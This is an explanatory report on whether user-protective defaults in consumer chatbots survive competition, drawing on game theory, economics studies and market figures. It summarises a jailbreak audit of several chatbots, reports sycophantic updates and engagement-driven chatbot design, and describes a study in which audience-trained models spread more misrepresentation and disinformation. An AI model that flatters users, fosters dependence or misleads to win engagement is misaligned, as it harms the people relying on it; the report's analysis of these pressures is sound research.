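# Whether User-Protective Defaults Survive Competition Among Consumer AI Products

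## Protective defaults and how AI companies compete

Character.AI is a companion app, a chatbot product in which people talk with invented characters for friendship, romance or role-play. Over time, the company restricted the version it offered teenagers by filtering the characters they could reach, limiting romantic conversations, adding notifications about time spent and giving parents a tool to follow their children's activity. Its chief executive, Karandeep Anand, told TechCrunch that these changes lost the company much of its under-18 user base, but he gave no figure. BusinessGhana republished the TechCrunch article as *Character AI is ending its chatbot experience for kids*. According to eWeek's *Character.AI to Ban Romantic AI Chats for Minors*, about 10% of the app's roughly 20 million monthly users were under 18 by late 2025, and Anand said that share had declined "as the app has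 evolved", so the restrictions may not be the only cause.

Most consumer AI products ship with some protective defaults, such as limits on flattery and the use of personal data, or stricter behaviour for minors. Some of these defaults reduce usage or revenue, so a rival may gain by leaving them out. Some people expect competition to strip such protections away, while others expect it to reward the companies that keep them. Still others think that market rules, such as liability law and app store terms, determine whether the protections survive.

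### Defaults and hard limits

A default is what a product does unless the user changes it. Many defaults are settings, such as whether the company trains its models on a user's conversations, whether the chatbot remembers earlier ones, or whether a parent gets an alert. These settings can favour the company or the user. In *Do Chatbot Developers Act Responsibly toward their Users?*, Aaronson and Moreno (2026) checked the websites of four developers in December 2025 and recorded that all four use personal data. They listed an opt-out for Google's Gemini and noted that the Chinese company DeepSeek offered none. With an opt-out, data use is still the default, so Gemini users are protected only if they find the setting and change it.

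Other defaults come from training, and there is often no setting to change them. They include the chatbot's tone, what it refuses to do and how it responds to someone in distress. A user can still try to change them in conversation, for instance by asking for blunter answers or rewording a refused request. Several of the features that worry legislators are of this type. *AI Chatbots* (2026), a study by JCOTS, the Virginia legislature's commission on technology and science, associates emotional harm with sycophancy (agreeing with or flattering the user more than is warranted), human-like design, and chatbots that prolong conversations or offer weak ways of ending them. The study also reports that there is little evidence so far of a general causal link.

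A hard limit is a protection that the user cannot switch off. In October 2025, after several lawsuits, Character.AI announced such a limit, saying it would end open-ended chat for users under 18 by 25 November. Fortune (2025) reported that until then it capped their chat time, at first at two hours a day. Teenagers kept access to other features, such as making videos and stories with the characters, according to Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety. A teenager can ignore a notification about time spent but cannot change a setting to restore the chats. However, the limit works only if Character.AI correctly identifies which users are under 18. The company planned to estimate age from users' behaviour and with outside tools, and to use facial recognition and identity documents where those failed.

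### Where the protection sits

Companies can build protections into the model, the system around it or the product's interface. They train some behaviour into the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, and every product built on that model inherits it. The surrounding system includes hidden instructions that steer each conversation, filters that screen messages and replies, and rules that treat minors differently. The interface includes what users can see and use, such as timers, reminders, parental dashboards and the settings menu.

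In *Online Harms AI Audit*, a Canadian study, Steel, Owen and Bridgman (2026) provide evidence on how much the layers matter. They divide the layers slightly differently, separating the model from two products built on it: the bare service that outside developers connect to (the API) and the app that the public uses. They ran 420 attacks on ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Meta AI, each a conversation of several turns meant to draw out harmful content. About 35% succeeded in full.

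Attack success rates varied widely between products. Attacks on Anthropic's small Haiku model through the API succeeded 2% of the time. Attacks on Gemini succeeded in 62% of runs through its API and 67% in its consumer app, so the app added essentially no protection. Attacks on Meta AI's app succeeded in only 5% of runs, because a filter blocked the request before the model could answer. ChatGPT's rate fell from 62% through the API to 38% in the app, but the app mostly served a different model, and Steel and colleagues could not tell whether the drop came from the model or from the app itself.

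These rates measure how well a protection holds up against someone trying to break it, so they are a poorer guide to what happens to a user who never tries. They do show that a refusal is weaker than a hard limit, since a persistent user can often persuade a model to comply. They also show that a company can reach a similar level of protection through training or through a filter. The choice matters under competition because a company can loosen a filter or edit hidden instructions without retraining the model. Outsiders will notice a missing break reminder much sooner than a slightly more flattering tone.

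### What counts as protective

A protective default is one that lowers a user's risk of harm, sometimes at a loss to the company. Testing whether a default is protective requires naming the harm and the group of users, then asking whether those users suffer less harm with the default than without it, counting any harm the default itself causes. The company's losses and the default's popularity are not part of the test.

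A break reminder, for example, might suggest a pause after an hour of chatting to prevent overuse. It is protective if people stop sooner. If they dismiss it and keep chatting, it has no effect, although the company can still cite it as a protection. The same reminder could shorten sessions in a user's first week but no longer do so by the third month.

The same test applies to a hard limit such as a ban on romantic role-play for adults, but the result is harder to judge. JCOTS found documented emotional harm among adults as well as minors, generally in people who had turned to chatbots for intimacy or mental health support. That finding gives little indication of how many adults role-play a romance without harm. A ban could also cause harm. In KQED's *AI Safety Expert Warns Parents to Watch Kids*, a bioethics professor at the University of California, Berkeley, warned that Character.AI's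 ban might leave young users susceptible to self-harm or suicide if they detached from a companion too quickly. The warning concerned children, but an attached adult could plausibly react in the same way. The case for calling an outright ban protective of adults as a group is therefore weak. The case is stronger for leaving romantic role-play off until an adult turns it on, since this barely inconveniences anyone who wants the feature.

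If a company trains its chatbot to agree less and to steer distressed people towards friends or a doctor, users may find the safer tone cold. Their complaints are not evidence against the tone, because someone with a delusion will probably dislike a reply that declines to confirm it, even if the reply helps. But a person who feels rebuffed may stop confiding in anyone, or may move to a more agreeable product. Whether the tone protects people depends on whether those most at risk keep talking to the chatbot, which the company can find out only by measuring it.

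### What it means for a default to survive

A protective default survives competition if it keeps protecting roughly as many people as before. It can fail in three ways. The company may remove or weaken it. It may stay in place but stop working, as when users learn to dismiss a reminder or children enter a false date of birth. Or users may leave for a product that never had it. Here, "erosion" means any of these.

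The protection that a market delivers is *N × s × k × e*, where *N* is the number of people using such products, *s* the share of them on products with the default, *k* the share of those who keep it on, and *e* the harm it prevents per person. In an invented example with 100 million users, if 60% use protected products and 90% of those keep the default on, it covers 54 million people. If a third of the users of protected products move to a rival without the default, coverage falls to 36 million, even though no company has changed anything. Counting only the companies that offer the default would not reveal this drop. It is unclear where the teenagers who left Character.AI went. Their risk may have fallen if they gave up chatbots, or risen if they found an app with fewer restrictions.

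The default effect is people's tendency to keep whatever option is preset. Changing a setting takes effort, many people never open the menu, and some read the preset as a recommendation. Two products with identical options can therefore protect very different numbers of people, although the measured strength of the effect varies considerably from one setting to another. The effect helps a company that presets data collection as much as one that presets privacy. Trained behaviour is different because there may be no setting to change. A user who dislikes a chatbot's manner can try to persuade it to change, put up with it or switch to another product.

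A stable equilibrium is a state in which no company gains by changing its own default while its rivals leave theirs unchanged. For example, two companies might each earn 10 if both keep a protective default and 8 if both drop it. If only one drops it, that company earns 12 and the other earns 7. The only stable equilibrium is for both to drop the default, because either company can go from 10 to 12 by dropping it, and a company that restored it alone would go from 8 to 7. This holds even though both would be better off at 10. If dropping the default also costs a company 3 in fines or lost trust, dropping it alone yields 9, so both companies keep it. If the cost is 1.5, one company keeps the default and the other drops it, since neither can do better by switching. Much of the disagreement about protective defaults is over how large these gains and costs are in practice.

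### The consumer market in late 2026

OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude, all general-purpose chatbots, lead the market. They compete with Meta AI, xAI's Grok, and companion apps such as Character.AI and Replika. About half of American adults and 64% of American teenagers use chatbots, according to Pew surveys that JCOTS cites, and 14% of adults use them for companionship or emotional support. JCOTS therefore sees no policy reason to separate companion apps from general chatbots that people use as companions. Most of the reach figures below come from International Business Times' *ChatGPT vs Gemini vs Grok vs Claude* (2026).

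| Product | Reach | Kind of figure | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | about 1.2 billion weekly users, late 2026 | company statement | International Business Times |
| Gemini | over 1 billion monthly users, August 2026 | company statement | International Business Times |
| Claude | about 245 million monthly users, May 2026 | outside estimate | International Business Times |
| Character.AI | about 20 million monthly users, late 2025 | press report | eWeek |

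The figures are not strictly comparable. A weekly count is a stricter measure than a monthly one, and CTV News noted that when OpenAI announced its first billion users in August, the total included users of its programming tool Codex and its workplace product. Market share depends even more on how it is measured. The analytics firm Sensor Tower put ChatGPT's share of the AI-assistant app market at 46.4% in May 2026, its first reading below half. Another firm, Apptopia, already had it at 45.3% early in the year, down from 69.1% in January 2025, according to Fortune (2026). Yet EconoTimes' *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions* (2026) reports an estimate that ChatGPT accounted for more than 81% of all web and app sessions across six chatbots in September. Both kinds of figure can be right if many people have a second chatbot but mostly use the first.

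It is therefore hard to tell from market shares how easily people switch. ChatGPT gained roughly 300 million weekly users during 2026, so a fall in its share doesn't necessarily mean that users left. New users may have started with other products, and existing users may have added a rival. The leading chatbots have free versions, so people can try another one without paying. A paid subscription, a long history of saved conversations or an attachment to one character discourages switching. Distribution does too. Google offers Gemini through Android phones, Gmail and Search, and people who settle for it because it is already there also get its other defaults.

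When users are unhappy with a product, it can be hard to tell which change caused their discontent. In 404 Media's *‘Lobotomized’*, Character.AI's users complain angrily about its guardrails, but also about advertisements, usage limits and a smaller choice of models. ChatGPT's growth slowed in autumn 2025 after a backlash against its GPT-5 model, according to PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Approaches 1 Billion Weekly Active User Milestone*, which also cites stronger competition as a cause.

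OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) lists consumer subscriptions, business contracts, usage fees from developers, and advertising as sources of income. Only about 100 million of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users pay, according to *OpenAI筹备IPO* (2026) from the Chinese news site 凤凰网. SiliconANGLE reports that advertisements go to users of the free version and the low-priced Go plan, who make up the vast majority of the audience; Anthropic mocked the decision to show them in a series of its own Super Bowl commercials. OpenAI maintains that advertising does not influence the chatbot's answers. According to Pulse 2.0's *OpenAI*, a user's settings partly determine how far the system draws on their wider ChatGPT activity to personalise the advertisements. The default for this use of data therefore bears directly on income.

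OpenAI's annualized advertising revenue grew from $1 billion in August 2026 to $3 billion just after the Cyber Monday sales on 30 November, though EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026) doubts that pace will last. Even at that peak, advertising made up only about 6% of the company's revenue of roughly $50 billion a year. The cost of a protective default depends partly on whether the user pays a subscription or sees advertisements. Subscribers pay the same fee however long their conversations are, and longer conversations use more computing power, so a reminder that ends one early can save the company money, although a subscriber who loses the habit may cancel. Users of the free version bring in money by seeing advertisements, so the same reminder can reduce revenue each time it ends a conversation.

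Companies track daily, weekly and monthly users, sessions, downloads and revenue, and which of these matters most can change. On 3 December 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told staff that "time-discounted revenue" would replace weekly users as the company's most important measure, ahead of a stock market listing planned for 2027. In the memo, described in *OpenAI makes revenue its 'north star' ahead of its planned IPO* (Constantin, 2026), he calls user counts "proxy metrics" and asks for projects that pay off in about six months rather than two years, though OpenAI still intends to add users.

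Discounting converts expected future income into its value today. At a rate of 10% a year, $100 due in two years counts as about $83. Discounting therefore makes a default that reduces sales now but builds trust over several years look less worthwhile, and counting only the first six months of income makes it look worse still. Defaults that shorten conversations can also reduce revenue without reducing the number of weekly users, because someone who takes a suggested break and returns the next day still counts as one weekly user but may have seen fewer advertisements. Revenue, unlike profit, excludes legal costs, so a harm that ends in a court settlement lowers revenue only if it causes customers to leave or stop paying.

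## The case that competition removes protective defaults

People who expect competition to remove protective defaults usually start with engagement, which companies measure by how often and how long people use a product. A break reminder, a less flattering tone or a ban on romantic role-play for teenagers will tend to lower it. *A Necessary Evil* (2026), a study of teenagers' privacy and safety settings on social media, describes how advertising-funded platforms depend on sustained attention and hold it with autoplay, notifications and personalised feeds. Some chatbot companies have similar aims. According to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *It's Time for Accountability* (2026), leaked documents showed that Meta was training chatbots to message users first, to "improve re-engagement and user retention". Other defaults, such as leaving conversations out of training, don't shorten conversations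 but do deprive the company of data.

The benefit of a protective default often comes late or goes unseen. Someone who closes an app at midnight because of a reminder never learns how the extra hour would have affected them. A flattering chatbot may take months to do harm, and a parent choosing between two apps has no practical way to test for that harm. Such protection is a hidden quality, meaning that it matters to buyers but they cannot observe it when they choose. The company therefore bears the cost of providing it immediately and may never get credit for it.

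Rivals can also copy the unprotected version easily, often without retraining a model. If one company gains users by removing a protection, the others can follow, and any company that keeps it loses users to all of them. Each company therefore drops the protection, even if all of them would prefer that everyone kept it.

Several campaigners hold versions of this view. *OpenAI’s plans for “erotica” proves why trust isn’t enough*, a Center for Humane Technology newsletter about OpenAI's plan to offer erotica to adults on ChatGPT, says AI's biggest problem "isn't technical—it's structural". It recommends a New York Times op-ed by Steven Adler, who used to lead product safety at OpenAI. According to the newsletter, Adler described how competitive pressure pushes companies to sacrifice safety and argued that the public cannot trust OpenAI's assurances.

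Americans for Responsible Innovation, a policy group that wants Congress to impose a duty of care on chatbot companies, is more concerned with voluntary promises. It warns that companies can "quietly" roll back their child safety features when these no longer suit the business, and that even if the large companies keep theirs, teenagers may turn to chatbots with fewer safeguards. Its evidence is that romantic and sexual role-play apps are popular among teenagers. This shows demand for such apps, but not that safeguards elsewhere drove anyone to them. The group also reports that Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026. The company had lost many of its teenage users after restricting its app, but it also faced claims that its products had contributed to teenagers' suicides, so the bankruptcy is weak evidence that companies can't afford to protect users.

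Anil Dash, who works in product development, writes in *How did we end up threatening our kids' lives with AI?* (2026) that technology executives treat any rival's success as a threat to their own survival. He adds that employees' pay often depends on how many people use the features they build. A user's growing dependence on a chatbot then counts as higher engagement, which the company rewards. Dash gives no figures on pay at AI companies, but his account explains how protections could disappear without a chief executive ordering their removal.

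### A two-company game

Suppose two companies, A and B, offer similar companion apps, and each must decide whether to keep a protective default. The profits below are illustrative, with A's listed first in each cell. They make dropping the default more tempting than in the earlier example.

| | B keeps the default | B drops the default |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps the default** | 10, 10 | 6, 13 |
| **A drops the default** | 13, 6 | 8, 8 |

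If B keeps the default, A earns 10 by keeping it too and 13 by dropping it. If B drops the default, A earns 6 by keeping it and 8 by dropping it. A therefore does better by dropping it whatever B does. B faces the same choice, so both drop the default and earn 8. As in the earlier example, neither gains by restoring the default alone.

This argument depends on the figure of 13, which is based on the assumption that users will move to the unprotected app or spend more time on it. If the figure were below 10, neither company would want to drop the default first. Experiments on whether users like sycophancy provide evidence about this figure, and penalties could lower it.

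The game also has only one round, but real companies compete for years and can respond to each other. Suppose the figures are monthly profits, and A expects that if it drops the default, B will eventually do the same for good. A gains 3 a month until B responds and loses 2 a month after that. If A discounts future profits at 10% a year, dropping the default pays only if B takes more than five years to respond. Two patient companies that watch each other closely could therefore both keep the default, even with these payoffs.

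That restraint can easily fail. B can respond only to a change it notices, and it may overlook a slightly more flattering tone. A new company with few users has little to lose if the others also drop the default. Impatience also makes a large difference. If A counts only the next six months of profit, roughly the payback period that OpenAI's president wants from new projects, dropping the default is profitable if B takes more than about ten weeks to respond.

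### Why warning customers may not work

A company that keeps its protections could try to compete by advertising them and warning its rival's customers about what they lack. Gabaix and Laibson, in *Shrouded Attributes, Consumer Myopia, and Information Suppression in Competitive Markets*, explain why this can fail. They study products with an extra cost that some buyers overlook, such as printer ink. Their lecture notes, *Shrouded Attributes and the Curse of Education* (2004), give the example of a bank account that charges a fee when the balance falls below a minimum. Sophisticated customers foresee the fee and can avoid it by cutting their spending earlier, while naive customers don't fully anticipate it.

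In an invented example of the model, an account costs the bank nothing to run, the fee comes to $30 a year, and avoiding it takes effort worth $10. Half the customers are naive and pay the fee, while the other half are sophisticated and avoid it, so the bank collects an average of $15 per customer. Competition forces the bank to give all of this back as a $15 welcome gift, which leaves it with no profit. After the gift, a naive customer who pays the $30 fee is $15 worse off, while a sophisticated customer who spends $10 worth of effort avoiding it is $5 better off.

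Now an honest bank opens, with no fee and no gift, and tells everyone about the first bank's fee. Naive customers who believe the warning become sophisticated. They would break even at the honest bank, but at the first bank they can take the gift, avoid the fee and come out $5 ahead, so they stay. The customers who already knew about the fee have no reason to move either. The honest bank has therefore reduced its rival's income but gained no customers.

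Gabaix and Laibson call this the "curse of debiasing". They say companies can keep hiding such costs in highly competitive markets, even when advertising is free. In *Shrouded Attributes*, a set of Duke University lecture slides, Sarver (2024) adds that competition may push profits to zero while inefficient contracts persist. Low profits therefore don't prove that customers are getting a good deal.

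The curse depends on customers being able to avoid the hidden cost easily. If avoiding the fee took effort worth $20, an informed customer would lose $5 by staying with the bank that hides it, and would switch to the honest bank.

Data collection fits the model fairly well, because a company that warns Gemini's users about how Google uses their data may just prompt them to opt out and keep using Gemini. Emotional dependence fits it badly, because a lonely person who relies on a companion app can't avoid the harm by changing a setting. Understanding the risk would give that person more reason to switch, although someone attached to one character might not believe the warning or might find leaving too painful.

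### When competition makes products more addictive

The customers in Gabaix and Laibson's model overlook a cost, but in *Addictive Platforms*, Ichihashi and Kim (2022) show that competition can make a product worse even when customers see exactly what they are getting. They model companies that give their service away and earn more the longer people use it. They define a more addictive service as one that is less worth joining but makes each additional minute more tempting once the user has joined.

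The platforms first choose how addictive to be. A user sees their choices, decides which platforms to join, and divides a limited amount of time among them. Competition has two opposing effects on how addictive the platforms choose to be. A user with alternatives can easily refuse an unattractive platform, which gives each platform a reason to be less addictive. But a platform can also take time from its rivals by being more addictive than they are.

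The second effect tends to win when the user's time is scarce. One formula that fits the model's assumptions sets the benefit from a platform at *v(a − d)*, where *a* is the time spent on it, *d* is its addictiveness and each further increase in *a − d* adds less benefit than the last. A user who has joined two platforms and has *A* hours to spend gets the most benefit by making *a − d* equal on both. The first platform's share is then:

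*a₁ = A/2 + (d₁ − d₂)/2*

Suppose the user has two hours and neither platform is addictive, so each gets one hour. If the first platform raises *d* to 0.5, it gets 75 minutes and the second gets 45. If the second then does the same, each is back to one hour, but *a − d* has fallen from 1 to 0.5 on both, so the user is worse off and neither platform has gained. A single platform would have no reason to become more addictive, since it would get both of this user's hours anyway.

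When the user has time to spare, competition instead makes a platform less addictive. A single platform can make itself more addictive to get more of the user's time, because the user's only alternative is to go without. Once a competitor appears, the user can refuse the first platform and still have something to use.

Time is probably scarce for a teenager who spends every free evening on companion apps and social media, and much less scarce for an adult who asks a chatbot two questions about a tax form. More competition could therefore make companion apps worse while improving chatbots that people use for brief tasks. This inference extends Ichihashi and Kim's reasoning to chatbots, which they did not study.

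How addictive platforms make their services also depends on how they earn money. In the model, platforms that charge a fixed price regardless of time spent do not make their services addictive, although under some conditions users are still better off with the free, addictive services. If making a service more addictive costs money, platforms can go so far that they would all earn more by cutting back together, as in the two-company game.

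Ichihashi and Kim's model assumes that users can see how addictive a platform is before they join, which probably makes it too optimistic about chatbots. If people can't judge this in advance, they can't refuse the more addictive product, so platforms face less pressure to be less addictive but still have an incentive to take users' time from rivals. On the other hand, Ichihashi and Kim say their model does not suit people who can join a platform and use it cautiously.

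### Evidence from other markets

Vehicle emissions tests in New York State provide evidence on how competition affects a protection that customers would rather avoid. Private businesses run the tests at a price fixed by the state, so they can't attract drivers by charging less. Drivers want to pass, and most of the businesses also want drivers' repair work. In *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013) analysed 28 million tests at 11,423 facilities from 2007 to 2010 and counted each facility's competitors within 0.2 miles.

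With controls for the car's type, age and mileage, and for the year and area, each additional competitor raised a facility's pass rate by about 0.09 percentage points. Since only 7% of cars fail on average, this means that facilities pass roughly one more in every hundred cars that should fail.

Healthier cars are unlikely to explain the higher pass rates. Facilities that test only their own organisation's vehicles have no customers to lose, and they did not become more lenient when other facilities were nearby. Competition raised pass rates for cars built from 1996 to 2000, whose results are easier to manipulate, but had almost no effect on newer ones. Businesses in their first year responded to competitors about four times as strongly as established ones. Facilities also had a clear commercial motive to pass cars, since owners whose cars failed were 11% less likely to return to the same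 facility the following year. Kellogg Insight's *What Volkswagen's Emissions Scandal Can Teach Us about Why Companies Cheat* describes related research on carmakers that also linked fiercer competition to more cheating on emissions.

The comparison with chatbots works best when users want what the protection withholds, such as agreement or romantic role-play. It also suggests that new apps with few users may drop protections before the market leaders do. However, users have some reason to want a protective default because it mainly benefits them, whereas a polluting car mostly harms people other than its driver.

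Credit ratings are a closer comparison for products whose quality is hidden. Rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay, and investors may not learn for years whether the judgement was sound. Borrowers pay for the ratings and prefer flattering ones. *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) examines what happened when a third agency, Fitch, challenged Moody's and Standard & Poor's. In the median industry, Fitch's share of corporate bond ratings rose from under a tenth in 1997 to about a third in 2007, and its share grew faster in some industries than in others.

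Where Fitch gained more market share, the two older agencies gave higher ratings, and their ratings explained less of the variation in bond yields. The ratings also became worse at predicting default. In industries where Fitch had a small share, companies that Standard & Poor's rated "speculative" were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as those it rated "investment grade", the safer category. Where Fitch had a large share, they were only 2.2 times as likely. Becker and Milbourn checked whether defaults in those industries had become harder to foresee, and found that companies' accounts predicted them as well as before.

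Becker and Milbourn think competition reduced the value of a good reputation. A credit rating agency that rates strictly gives up income now in the hope of earning more later, and a strong rival reduces those later earnings. An AI company that protects users in order to build trust could face the same problem. But Becker and Milbourn also cite research in which competition improved the work of stock analysts, whose short-term forecasts soon prove right or wrong. Competition may therefore do less damage where users quickly notice that a protection has failed.

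The evidence on ratings is also disputed. *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (Bae, Kang and Wang, 2015) re-examined Fitch's growth and found no relation between its market share and the level of ratings after controlling for unobserved differences between industries. For government debt, *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality* reports that Moody's and Standard & Poor's gave higher ratings after Fitch gained market share but lower ratings after another agency, DBRS, did, so the effect of a new competitor apparently depends on the competitor.

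Competition might also make people less scrupulous, apart from its effect on profits. Huber, Dreber and colleagues tested this in *Competition and moral behavior* (2023) by randomly assigning 18,123 participants to 45 online experiments, each designed by a different research team. In one experiment, people were paid for each puzzle they reported solving. Some could also win a bonus by reporting more than another participant, and the researchers measured how much people exaggerated. Other teams measured donations to charity or generosity towards other players.

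Across all 45 experiments, competition worsened behaviour by about 0.085 standard deviations, less than half of what researchers usually call a small effect. Results varied widely. Four experiments found a statistically significant negative effect and one found a significant positive effect. The half of the designs that other teams had rated highest showed no clear effect overall. The participants were strangers playing online for small sums, so the results are a poor guide to how executives behave. Still, they give little support to the idea that competition corrupts people in general. The argument about protective defaults doesn't depend on that idea, because a company can drop a default simply to avoid losing customers.

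### Language models trained to win an audience

A company can also weaken a protection unintentionally, as OpenAI did with a 2025 update that made ChatGPT sycophantic. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested whether training a language model to beat a competitor has similar side effects. They had two small models, Qwen and Llama, write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. Each model wrote two versions for every product, candidate or news story. GPT-4o mini simulated an audience of 20 people, each with a short biography, who chose between the versions. El and Zou then trained each model on the versions that most of the audience preferred. In a second method, they also trained it to predict the audience's reasons.

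They compared each trained model with its original version in head-to-head contests, and used another model, GPT-4o, to look for harmful content in the output of both. These are some of their results for the second method, where the gain is the trained model's win rate above 50%:

| Task | Model | Gain (percentage points) | Type of harm | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
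| Sales | Qwen | 0.5 | misrepresentation | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Sales | Llama | 5.9 | misrepresentation | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Elections | Qwen | 3.0 | disinformation | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Elections | Llama | 4.9 | disinformation | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Social media | Qwen | 7.5 | disinformation | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Social media | Llama | 2.4 | disinformation | 7.78% | 5.53% |

Harmful content became more common in five of the six cases, even though El and Zou had instructed the models to stay truthful. In one example, a trained model advertised a watch case as silicone, which the product description did not mention. The largest relative increase was 189%, but that was a rise from under 2% of posts to just under 5%. Some of the paper's headline comparisons also mix results from different models. The abstract pairs a 4.9% gain in votes with a 22.3% rise in disinformation, but the first figure comes from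 Llama and the second from Qwen.

The simulated audience is a more serious limitation. El and Zou acknowledge that real people can draw on outside knowledge and punish a fabricated claim, which could reduce the harm. Real customers can also return a disappointing product and avoid the seller next time, but the simulated customers judged only the text. El and Zou also tested the sales pitches on people, who preferred those from the trained Llama model in 520 of 925 choices, or 56%. This confirms that the training made the pitches more persuasive, but it doesn't show that buyers would tolerate false claims once they discovered them.

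The results also varied with the audience. When El and Zou replaced the biographies with demographic profiles, which listed details such as age, education and income, the trained models still won more contests. Misrepresentation in sales rose by 18% on average and populist language in elections by 19%. But election disinformation did not change on average, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour on social media fell by about 6%. None of the tasks involved a long relationship between a chatbot and one user, which is where sycophancy and emotional dependence would do the most harm.

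## The case that competition rewards protective defaults

A company that serves the same people month after month risks losing them if it treats them badly. Easy switching lets users move to a rival with fewer protections, but it also lets them leave a company that lets them down. On this view, a protective default reduces engagement somewhat now but benefits the company later, because users stay, recommend the product or agree to pay for it.

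### What a reputation is worth

Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, worked out when the threat of losing customers is enough to keep a seller honest. In their model, buyers cannot judge quality before they buy, no court enforces the seller's promises, and managers place no value on honesty for its own sake. A seller can promise high quality, supply the minimum and keep the savings. But buyers discover the true quality when they use the product and tell every other buyer, and nobody pays that seller for high quality again.

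Even news that spreads this fast does not keep sellers honest if competition has pushed the price down to the cost of high quality. An honest seller then earns nothing extra, so it loses nothing when customers leave. Buyers foresee the cheating and pay only for minimum quality. Klein and Leffler's solution is a price premium, which gives honest sellers a continuing profit that they would lose by cheating. If *H* is the profit from one honest period, *C* the profit from one period of cheating and *r* the interest rate per period, the seller stays honest as long as:

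*C / H < (1 + r) / r*

For a company that discounts the future at 10% a year, cheating pays only if it brings in more than 11 times an honest year's profit. For a very impatient company that discounts the future at 50% a year, the figure is 3. Sellers can also spend heavily on assets they could not resell, such as a brand, to show that they have something to lose. Klein and Leffler therefore treat expensive advertising as a sign that a company will probably keep its promises.

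Most chatbot users pay nothing, so any continuing profit has to come from subscriptions, advertising or the prospect of future income. Goldman (2026) reported in *OpenAI vs. Anthropic Super Bowl ad clash* that OpenAI was valued at roughly $500 billion though it was far from profitable, and that Anthropic was raising money at a $350 billion valuation while losing billions a year. Investors were paying for expected future profits, which a loss of trust could put at risk, whereas a small companion app with poor prospects has much less future profit to lose.

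The model also depends on customers recognising bad quality once they have experienced it. Klein and Leffler note that the premium must be higher if buyers share information poorly or forget what they learn, or if uninformed buyers keep entering the market. All of this applies to chatbots, where conversations are private and harm can take months to appear. Reputation should therefore protect users better against a data leak than against sycophancy.

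Business customers can judge quality better than consumers because they can run trials, and they can withdraw their contracts. They matter a great deal to Anthropic, which earns its income from business contracts and paid subscriptions, according to its *Claude is a space to think*. It could lose some of those contracts after a scandal over its consumer app. But a company can protect its business customers separately. OpenAI exempts the business and education versions of ChatGPT from advertising, according to its *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), so the protections these customers demand do not automatically extend to people on the free version.

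Staff can also leave. Goldman recounts that Anthropic's founders left OpenAI over disagreements about safety, commercialisation and the leadership of its chief executive, Sam Altman, so their departure also created a competitor. Concern for reputation may be one reason OpenAI shelved its planned adult mode, but it is hard to separate from other motives.

### When enough users notice

In the two-company game, if only one company dropped its default, it earned 13 because no users left in response. Suppose instead that a share *s* of users notice the change and leave, which reduces that company's earnings by 10*s*. These users give up such apps altogether, so the other company gains nothing.

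| | B keeps the default | B drops the default |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps the default** | 10, 10 | 6, 13 − 10*s* |
| **A drops the default** | 13 − 10*s*, 6 | 8 − 10*s*, 8 − 10*s* |

If B keeps the default, A earns 10 by keeping it too and 13 − 10*s* by dropping it. These are equal when *s* is 0.3, and above that level both companies keep the default. Below 0.2, both drop it as before. Between 0.2 and 0.3, one company keeps it and the other drops it, because a company whose rival has dropped the default earns more by keeping it (6) than by dropping it too (8 − 10*s*).

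A's threshold stays at 0.3 even if the users who leave join B, because it depends only on what A loses. The threshold falls if the users who notice bring in more revenue than average. If each brings in twice as much as a typical user, as a group of mostly paying subscribers might, dropping the default stops being profitable at 0.15.

For *s* to reach 0.3, enough users must notice the change, dislike it and leave. If 60% of users notice and half of those leave, *s* is 0.3. If only 20% notice, *s* cannot exceed 0.2 even if they all leave. Almost everyone notices an advertisement, but few people may notice a slightly more flattering tone, and experiments on user preferences suggest that some would welcome it.

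### Competition among biased advisers

Users can also benefit from competition without switching providers, by comparing what rival chatbots tell them. In *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026) study a user, Alice, who can consult AIs from several companies, none of which fully shares her interests. She has to choose an action without knowing all the facts that determine its outcome. Each company first settles how its AI will converse, for example by training and releasing a model, and designs it to steer Alice towards the outcomes the company prefers. Alice sees how the AIs behave, talks to them and then acts.

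Collina and colleagues assume that some weighted mix of the companies' interests comes close to Alice's. Write *u(a, y)* for the value to Alice of action *a* when the facts are *y*, and *Uᵢ(a, y)* for its value to company *i*. There must be weights *wᵢ*, none of them negative and together adding up to 1, and a constant *c*, such that for every action and every state of the facts:

*| w₁U₁(a, y) + … + wₖUₖ(a, y) + c − u(a, y) | ≤ ε*

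Here *k* is the number of companies and *ε* is the largest gap allowed between the mix and Alice's interests. The condition can hold with a small *ε* even if every company's own interests are far from hers.

In their example, a doctor consults medical AIs, each built or sponsored by a drug company. In the invented figures below, each company's payoff is the patient's benefit, plus 0.2 if the doctor prescribes its own drug.

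| | Drug X | Drug Y |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit to the patient | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Value to the maker of X | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Value to the maker of Y | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Average of the two makers | 0.6 | 0.7 |

The maker of X wants the doctor to prescribe the worse drug, but the two companies' biases cancel because each favours a different drug. The average of their values is exactly 0.1 above the patient's benefit for each drug, so adding *c* = −0.1 makes it match the doctor's aim, and *ε* is zero. If the maker of Y had no AI on the market, the doctor would hear only from a company that prefers X.

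Collina and colleagues prove three results, all of which apply to any stable equilibrium.

- Alice talks to all the AIs. If a single AI that fully shared her interests could teach her the best action, she does almost as well as she would with that AI, losing at most 2*ε*.
- Alice reports her beliefs honestly and tends to choose better actions, but doesn't always choose the best one. She still does nearly as well as if she had all the AIs' information, provided that this information largely substitutes for her own. Her loss includes 2*ε* plus further amounts for imperfect estimates and imperfect choices.
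- Alice evaluates every AI and then uses only the one that serves her best. She again loses at most 2*ε* compared with an AI that fully shares her interests, and this requires no assumption about how her information relates to theirs.

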